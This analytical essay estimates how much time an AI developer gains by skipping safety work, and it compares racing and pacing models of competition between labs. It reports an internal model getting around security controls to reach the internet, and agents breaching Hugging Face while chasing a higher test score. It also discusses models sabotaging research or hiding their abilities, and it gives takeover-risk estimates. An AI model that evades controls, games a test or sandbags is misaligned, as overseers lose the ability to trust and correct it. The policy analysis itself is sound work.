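A trailing developer that skips safety work saves at most the time that work takes, and some precautions take very little time. AI developers do safety research, test models before using or selling them, and protect them from theft. In November 2026, Anthropic also began deliberately delaying some of its work.

### Safety research

If Gan's full-speed developer stopped its safety research and moved that compute into making models more capable, the share it spends on capability would rise from 50 to 55 percent. By the arrival formula from the previous section,

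2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/55) × 1.83 = 2.74

so *T* is about 17.5 months instead of 18, a saving of 16 days. A laggard with half the leader's compute would save about 18 days.

A different split of compute gives a similar result. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses the example of a company that spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities, 4 percent on programs that screen for misuse and 4 percent on research that does not advance capabilities. If the company's takeoff period also lasted 18 months, moving both 4 percent shares into capabilities would save about 20 days.

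Ending safety research saves little time and adds a lot of danger. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the hazard rate at every later stage. Half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, so a developer that ends its safety research learns at half the usual speed. With the baseline numbers, this roughly doubles the total hazard the developer creates during the takeoff period. If one of three equally dangerous developers did this, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 percent to about 84 percent, or from 25 percent to about 32 percent. The assumption about learning is a guess, but it would have to be badly wrong for saving 16 days to be worth the added risk to anyone who bears it.

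Devoting more compute to safety slows a developer only if that compute is taken from capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers should eventually have to devote at least 25 percent of their compute to safety. If the extra 20 percentage points came from capability research, the 18-month takeoff period in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, would last 21 months, but it would stay at 18 if they came from serving customers. The paper finds that safety research done with compute taken from serving customers, with most of it done early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent. A laggard that skipped this research would gain time only if it used the compute for capability research rather than for serving customers.

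### Testing, security and public release

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a developer that saves copies of a model during training and tests each one for a fixed period, at first 10 days and later perhaps 90. Training continues during the tests, but staff cannot use a copy for other work until its tests are over. A laggard that skipped the tests would therefore start using each new model in its research 10 to 90 days sooner.

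Delays to public release have been longer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amodei said the wait probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, eight months after it first had the models and only four after it began selling them widely, Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

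A trailing developer that released a model without waiting for safeguards might gain four months of sales, but not four months of research, because a company can use a model internally before selling it. The sales would help it in the race only later, if it spent the money on chips or staff.

Security work mostly takes staff time. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company's staffing changes are a better guide than the number of fixes to how much research this work displaced. In recent months it moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and by the end of November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior research leaders.

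Greenblatt's equation, which raises labour to the power of 0.55, gives a rough estimate of how much a company would slow its software progress by moving capability researchers to security. If it moved 100 of its 1,000 capability researchers, progress would slow to 0.9^0.55, or about 94 percent, of its former speed. The company would lose nearly two days of progress a month until they returned, and more if it moved its best researchers. A laggard that kept everyone on capabilities would avoid this loss, but its models would be easier to steal.

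Some precautions would slow developers far more. The AI Futures Project imagines companies agreeing to use AI algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. It also suggests forbidding models to reason at length in ways people cannot read. If a tenfold loss of efficiency had the same effect as a tenfold cut in research compute, it would add 15 months to Gan's takeoff period. A laggard that refused such a precaution while the leader accepted it could close almost any realistic gap.

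### Waiting periods

A waiting period slows a developer down more when AI is improving quickly, because the new model is then much better than the one the developer has to keep using. Suppose each month's improvement in AI makes research 5 percent faster. A developer using models that are two months old works at 1/1.05², or 91 percent, of the speed it could reach with the newest ones, and loses almost three days a month. If each month's improvement made research 20 percent faster, it would work at 69 percent of that speed and lose about nine days a month.

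Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates from December 2026 for two milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the first, the Superhuman AI Researcher, as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The second milestone, AI that surpasses top experts, ends the takeoff period.

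Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by a median of about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's experimental 14-day period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it throughout takeoff. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer period also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier, so it may cause less delay.

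Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's forecasting model separately. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They say the delays are not longer because developers keep working with their best approved model, which is only slightly behind the newest.

Research slows during each 14-day wait but does not stop, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day period hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI, will follow once rapid self-improvement begins. If all research stopped for 14 days after each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. Both forecasts are less than half that.

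A laggard may be able to avoid the delay without breaking the rule. If "the frontier" means the best model in the industry, a laggard's new models do not advance it, so the waiting period would not apply until the laggard caught up.

Limits on research compute would slow the leader more. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Gan's formula gives a delay of about nine months if the share is cut from 64 percent to 15 percent. According to elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a cap takes effect immediately, while waiting periods have a larger effect in the long run. A trailing developer would therefore gain more by evading a cap that constrains the leader than by skipping an ordinary safety test, although auditors would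 presumably look for cap violations first.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and the models' alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

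Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The main reason is that Anthropic can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks and use whatever it finds in the delayed run. annawang calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". Developers can also keep improving existing models through later stages of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes a similar weakness in a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit how well pretrained models predict text, since the limit would miss progress made after pretraining.

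New chips also make up some of the lost time. If a company's compute doubles every six months, it has 17 percent more after six weeks. A training run that would have taken 100 days then takes about 85, provided the run gets its share of the new chips.

Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are so close together. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by releasing a model six weeks late. But he is comparing when rivals finish or release particular models, while Lifland's estimate concerns when AI becomes dangerous. Both could be right, since a laggard that did not delay might gain six weeks in the market but only a few days in the race to automate research.

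The pretraining delay might also have set Anthropic back less than it appears. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic's staff transfers are a further setback, though, and may slow its research more than the delay does.

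### Set against a smaller budget

The table shows how much time a trailing developer would gain on the leader by skipping each precaution that the leader kept. These gains are estimates rather than measurements, and they come from different models with different endpoints, so they cannot be added together.

| Precaution skipped | Time gained | Finishing line | Estimate based on |
|---|---|---|---|
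| Safety research, 5% of compute | 16 days | AI that surpasses experts | Gan |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 4 weeks | AI that surpasses experts | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 14 days | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months | AI that surpasses experts | Lifland |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |

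A laggard with half the leader's research compute loses 4.1 months to the leader over Gan's takeoff period. Skipping the 60 to 90 day waiting period is the only shortcut that saves enough time to make up for that, and only if the two companies start level. The company in the opening example also starts three months behind, so it still wouldn't catch up.

### What an accident costs the developer

Weak safeguards can lose a developer time, as they did for OpenAI in 2026. It had to pause training after the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, according to another Axios article, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around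 security controls and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). That pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

OpenAI's August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, longer than the 16 days a developer would gain by ending its safety research. But they probably set OpenAI back by less than 25 days, for the same reason that Anthropic's six-week delay sets it back by only a few days. OpenAI's other research could continue during the pauses, and it could use the results when training resumed. Stricter rules may slow OpenAI more in the long run. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and models must pass a review before staff can use them.

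Suppose skipping a safety step saves *g* days but adds a probability *p* of an accident that delays work by *L* days. Skipping the step saves time on average if *g* is greater than *p* × *L*. If it saves 16 days and an accident would stop work for 60 days, skipping it loses time on average when it adds more than about 27 percentage points to the chance of an accident. If the accident would stop work for a year, the limit is about 4 points.

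A laggard that cares only about winning might accept a high chance of a long stoppage to save 16 days if it trails by less than that, because it would otherwise lose. If it trails by five months, it would gain almost nothing from the extra risk, because saving 16 days would still leave it behind.

#### Lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. A lawsuit costs money and takes up managers' attention even if the company wins, and a court could order the company to change how it operates.

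The threat of a lawsuit deters a laggard less if the race is short. A major case can take years, while Gan's takeoff period lasts 18 months, so a developer might expect to win the race before it has to pay damages. Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they follow AI regulations, but he does not think liability is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is essential but says it does not give companies the right incentives on its own.

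#### Lost trust

A reputation for carelessness may drive away staff. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually take more interest in the practice after a few recruits do so. If he is right, a trailing developer that cuts safety to make up for a shortage of skilled people could make the shortage worse.

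This evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from seeming responsible. Mowshowitz adds that applicants may praise Anthropic's practices to show they would fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care. Customers can also prefer weaker safeguards. According to Constantin, Amodei said that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point.

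#### Models that spoil the research

A developer that relies on AI for its research has another reason not to skip testing. A model with goals its developer did not intend might do poor work on purpose, hide its abilities in tests, or try to give its successor the same goals. The AI Futures Project recommends that a company stop using any model it catches doing this until the company has good protections. The company would then have to go back to an older model and check the work the new one had done.

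Even slight sabotage by a developer's own models could cancel the speed it gains by cutting safety work. Moving the 5 percent safety share into research makes research about 4.9 percent faster at each level of capability. If the models then spoiled just under 5 percent of the research without anyone noticing, the developer would be no faster than before. If they spoiled 10 percent, a takeoff period that should have lasted 18 months would last 19.2. These figures don't estimate how likely sabotage is. The danger should grow as AI takes over more of the research, because people will check less of it and models will be better at hiding what they do.

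### Whether safety work also improves products

If safety research makes models more useful, a developer that stops doing it gives up some progress. The AI Futures Project expects most research to contribute to both safety and capability. In one of its scenarios, companies spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, which advances capability as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research would. If safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as capability compute does, ending a 5 percent safety programme would save about 13 days instead of 16.

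The benefit of skipping safety work probably depends on the type of work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably should also make it a better assistant for customers and researchers, whereas filters that block dangerous biology questions will sometimes block legitimate ones. Anthropic had a lead of several months in early 2026 despite precautions that Amodei says cost it sales, so a careful company can lead, though this does not show that being careful helped.

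The spillover from safety to capability could help a laggard. The AI Futures Project wants developers to publish most of the results and code from their required safety research, so that none gains a private advantage from it. A laggard that evaded the research requirement could then read the leader's findings and use its own compute for capabilities. It would save the same few weeks at less risk to itself, if the leader's methods worked on its models.

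## What a lead is worth to a safety-focused developer

A developer that is ahead can use its lead for safety. It can pause or slow work on improving its models and use the time to study them and protect them from theft. Its *usable lead* is the time it can spend this way before a less careful rival passes it.

### From lead to usable lead

Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a rival with equal compute. The rival saves 1.5 months by copying the leader's methods and another month by skipping precautions that the leader keeps. If both otherwise do ordinary research, the leader has 3.5 months left to spend. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. They are close to some of the estimates in earlier sections, but those estimates come from different models.

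The rival may also try a high-variance project. One option is the untried training method from the opening section, which gains five months or loses three compared with ordinary work. Another is a moderate project that gains or loses two months.

| The rival's research | Chance | Leader's usable lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | – | 3.5 months |
| Moderate project succeeds | 40% | 1.5 months |
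| Moderate project fails | 60% | 5.5 months |
| Long shot succeeds | 20% | None; the rival passes by 1.5 months |
| Long shot fails | 80% | 6.5 months |

The leader usually has to decide how long to spend on safety without knowing how the rival's project turned out. If the rival tries the long shot, it has a 20 percent chance of passing even a leader that spends no time on safety, so the long shot is no reason to spend less than 3.5 months. The moderate project is a reason to spend less, because a leader that spent the full 3.5 months would lose first place 40 percent of the time, while one that spent less than 1.5 months would keep it. The usable lead therefore depends on how much risk of losing first place the leader will accept.

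The usable lead can be longer than the lead itself if the rival has fewer chips or has relied on copying a leader that then stops. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to close a gap of four to eight months, because it has relied on copying.

A leader with more compute can also do more safety research without stopping capability research. Suppose it has twice its rival's compute and each puts half into capability research. The leader can cut its share to a quarter and still match the rival's pace. If it moves the freed compute into safety research, that share rises from 5 to 30 percent, and by Gan's formula its safety knowledge builds up 1.7 times as fast. It takes 22 months to finish instead of 18 but keeps its head start. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks democracies could use a compute advantage over authoritarian rivals in this way. But he warns that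 once AI does the research, progress may be so fast that even a five- to tenfold cut in compute gains little time.

The leader must also choose when to use its lead to slow down. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, which a developer at full speed crosses in the last three months. The AI Futures Project would save most of the slowdown for this late stage, when AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. Starting earlier also has advantages, because safety knowledge lowers the danger at every later stage, and a leader with poor security has less for thieves to steal while its models are still weak.

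### When a leader will stop and wait

A profit-seeking leader will use its lead for safety only if stopping is profitable. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model when it is. Two AI firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at every moment. A *safety threshold*, representing the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and may become more likely the further the firm is above the threshold.

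A firm's profit at any moment is

e^(*αA* − *βB*)

where *A* is its own capability, *B* is its rival's, and *α* is larger than *β*. Progress by one firm raises its own profit and lowers its rival's, but equal progress by both raises both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In *racing*, both firms always develop at full speed. In *pacing*, a firm that is behind still develops at full speed, but the leader does so only until it is a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does, which removes the danger. The leader gives up its whole lead, and in return its rival slows down too.

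The leader may choose a distance of zero. But a more capable leader earns more while it waits, so it may keep advancing for a short time before stopping, even though this adds danger. If safety is already too far behind, the leader never stops, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed to a disaster for too long. A lead therefore helps with safety only if the leader stops early enough.

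Whether pacing or racing can last depends on the hazard rate above the threshold, taken here as a constant, *h*, for simplicity. When both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and avoids the hazard *h*. If *h* is below that figure, pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing. If the rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows down gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. If *h* is above this higher figure, the leader does better by slowing down, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. If *h* is between the two figures, both pacing and permanent racing are equilibria.

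Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 65 percent and cuts its rival's by a third (*α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.4), and safety advances half as fast as capability can. The two thresholds are then 0.05 and 0.25 a year. The firms race if the annual chance of disaster is below about 5 percent, and racing cannot last if it is above about 22 percent. In between, they may or may not race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

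Both firms would prefer pacing in this middle range, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader with a small lead is exactly on the threshold. If it slows down while its rival keeps racing, it is safe for a while but loses the lead, and its expected profit is 1.5 percent lower than if it had raced from the start.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Pacing would also be easier if the firms counted the harm a disaster does to everyone else, which the model leaves out.

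#### How secrecy undermines pacing

These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress. If rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, a firm can race in secret until then. If deployment is six months away and developing safely halves a firm's speed, the racing firm gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before anyone can respond.

In the middle range, the threat of a race in response can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits for the example above, with profits discounted at 20 percent a year:

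| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 6% a year | 4 months |
| 8% a year | 12 months |
| 15% a year | 44 months |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models for about four months before their general release in 2026, so disclosure delays of this length are realistic. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators from outside groups such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten these delays by reporting on models before deployment.

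### What one developer's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, the *value of a month* measures what the leader's extra months are worth. It is the fall in cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period) when development takes one month longer. For three labs racing at full speed, it is 8.3 percent a month if the race carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 1.7 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance.

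These figures are in units of cumulative hazard, not percentage points of probability. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. Subtracting 0.083 from *H* leaves a chance of about 73 percent, so one more month for all three labs lowers the risk by about two percentage points. In the lower-risk case, the reduction is a little over one percentage point.

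A single lab achieves less by taking longer, because it creates only a third of the danger. If one of the three labs took an extra 3.5 months (the usable lead in the example above), Gan's figures imply that the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent. If all the danger came from the leader, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it would fall to about 67 percent. The risk would fall further in either case if the leader also moved more compute into safety.

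The delay also lowers the leader's chance of winning the commercial prize. In Gan's calibration, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning it, compared with 33 percent when all three are level. The same formula gives a lab with a six-month lead a 44 percent chance, so a leader that used up all six months would lose about 11 percentage points.

Racing labs accept little delay. A racing lab will wait another month only if the month is worth at least 8.3 percent, while labs under a common rule would wait for a month worth just 0.25 percent. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the racing lab's threshold.

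Gan also calculates what happens if one lab slows down drastically and its two rivals then choose their best responses. All three start with half their compute in capability research and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

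The rivals slow down a little because each now has one serious competitor instead of two. But even a lab that almost stops its capability research achieves only 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would. A voluntary agreement on speed would not solve the problem, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan finds that even if every lab put 25 percent of its compute into safety, racing labs would respond by raising their research share to 75 percent. The risk would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed.

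In Gan's model, labs choose their research shares once and cannot react as the race unfolds. A leader therefore cannot persuade others to follow its example, and it cannot speed up again when a rival comes close. The model may understate what a leader could achieve by going first.

### How much risk a longer lead removes

The AI Futures Project estimates how much America could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by using its lead over China. In its worked example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI takes over irreversibly. The government could instead cap the risk each company creates, as estimated by outside assessors with employee-level access. The group judges that this could lower the chance of takeover to around 40 percent while keeping America ahead.

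The group says that a 40 percent total risk allows each of three companies to add about 1 percent a month. That is right for an 18-month takeoff, over which the combined risk would reach 42 percent. If the cap stretched the takeoff to 30 months, each company could add only about 0.6 percent a month. The group offers the numbers as an example and says it is highly uncertain about them.

Gan gets a similar result, a 47 percent risk, for a common rule that can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year. But Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's 75 and 40 percent, so this is not independent support. The deadline matters a lot in Gan's model. With no limit on the delay, the best common rule takes 69 months and leaves a 6 percent risk.

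Greenblatt thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be perhaps 20 percent if Anthropic had a three-month lead, which he considers an optimistic case for the company. A lead of two or three years, used well for safety, would lower the chance substantially, but he doesn't expect any developer to have one. His overall estimate of the chance of a takeover is about 40 percent.

Greenblatt's 20 percent risk estimate for a three-month lead is half the AI Futures Project's figure for a slowdown that uses much more time. This doesn't show that a short lead works better, because the two estimates rest on different views of the danger and different assumptions about who is leading. According to Gan, Greenblatt also estimated in 2025 that the risk would be 75 percent in a takeoff with almost no safety effort. He evidently thinks a developer's effort matters a great deal, as well as the length of its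 lead.

### Whether to lead for the sake of safety

Amodei argues that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry towards better practice in what he calls a "race to the top". When one company shows that a precaution is possible, recruits, customers and the press push its rivals to match it. He says a company that is behind can also do this, though less powerfully, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He rejects the idea that careful developers should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also opposes a pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

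In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. No American company is far enough ahead of the others to take an extra year, so his plan relies on coordination as well as leadership. It calls for evaluators inside every leading company, an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the pace of progress, and an attempt to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

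Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks that even a year or two would be too short. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The group wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The group estimates that America can gain at most about a year by slowing down on its own, while an agreement could gain years or even decades.

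Amodei replies that stopping is infeasible as well as undesirable. The AI Futures Project itself lists serious obstacles. An agreement needs China's consent and checks that a government cannot evade, and both take time to arrange. An agreement could also leave huge numbers of chips idle, which could drive a very fast takeoff if it collapsed. Greenblatt thinks the most useful agreements would be harder to enforce than the easiest arms-control treaties, but still possible. He doubts governments have the will to try.

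Amodei would use a lead to raise standards and keep authoritarian states behind, while the AI Futures Project would use it as time to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues object to seeking a lead at all. If the first country to build superintelligent AI might dominate the others, each country has reason to fear its rivals' progress. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so countries can easily disagree about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. An American sprint could therefore start a race, risking both war and loss of control of AI.

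Gan's results support applying this argument to companies. If arriving early did not improve a lab's chance of winning the prize, the three labs would cut their capability research to 0.33 percent of compute, and the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If they all published their findings at once, they would slow down as much as under the common rule. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race because they resisted turning their voluntary commitments into law.

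But one developer cannot end the race by dropping out. In Gan's model, the two remaining labs still put 35 percent of their compute into capability research. The objection is therefore stronger against a government that starts a national sprint than against a company that is a few months ahead of rivals who are already racing. Even that company would add to the pressure to race if it tried to widen its lead instead of using it for safety work.

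### Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead

Anthropic has made part of its caution depend on its lead. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take regardless and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

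Under the revised policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development where necessary, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted by Axios. It also says it will try to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Neither promise covers a leader with a less careful rival close behind, which is where the models predict the greatest pressure to cut safety.

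The change was smaller than it may seem, because earlier versions already let Anthropic revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points this out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), and accepts that the company had given the impression of a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the rewrite. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could trigger very burdensome precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

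Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It used that freedom in November to delay its next pretraining run, despite having close competitors. A rival therefore cannot assume that Anthropic will speed up as soon as the gap closes, even though Anthropic has not promised to hold back.

Much also depends on what counts as "significant". If the leader in the six-month example insisted on keeping a three-month margin, it could give up only about two weeks of its 3.5 months of usable lead. American companies are usually only a few months apart, so under a strict definition the promise would rarely apply.

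A laggard that wants to win has a reason to hide its progress from a leader with such a policy, because the promise depends on how large the leader believes its lead is. If the leader thinks it is six months ahead but is really three months ahead, it may go on delaying while the laggard closes in. However, the laggard cannot sell a model it keeps secret or use it to attract investors. Embedded evaluators would make hiding harder only if the leader learned what they found.

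A laggard that visibly closes in on the leader should expect the leader to speed up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, by contrast, the leader waits for its rival to draw level because it expects both to slow down afterwards. Anthropic's promise to delay ends before a rival draws level, unless that rival is equally careful. A laggard willing to accept the same precautions could therefore keep the leader cautious by adopting them and letting outsiders verify that it has. It would give up the time it might have gained by cutting safety, which is a few weeks for most precautions.
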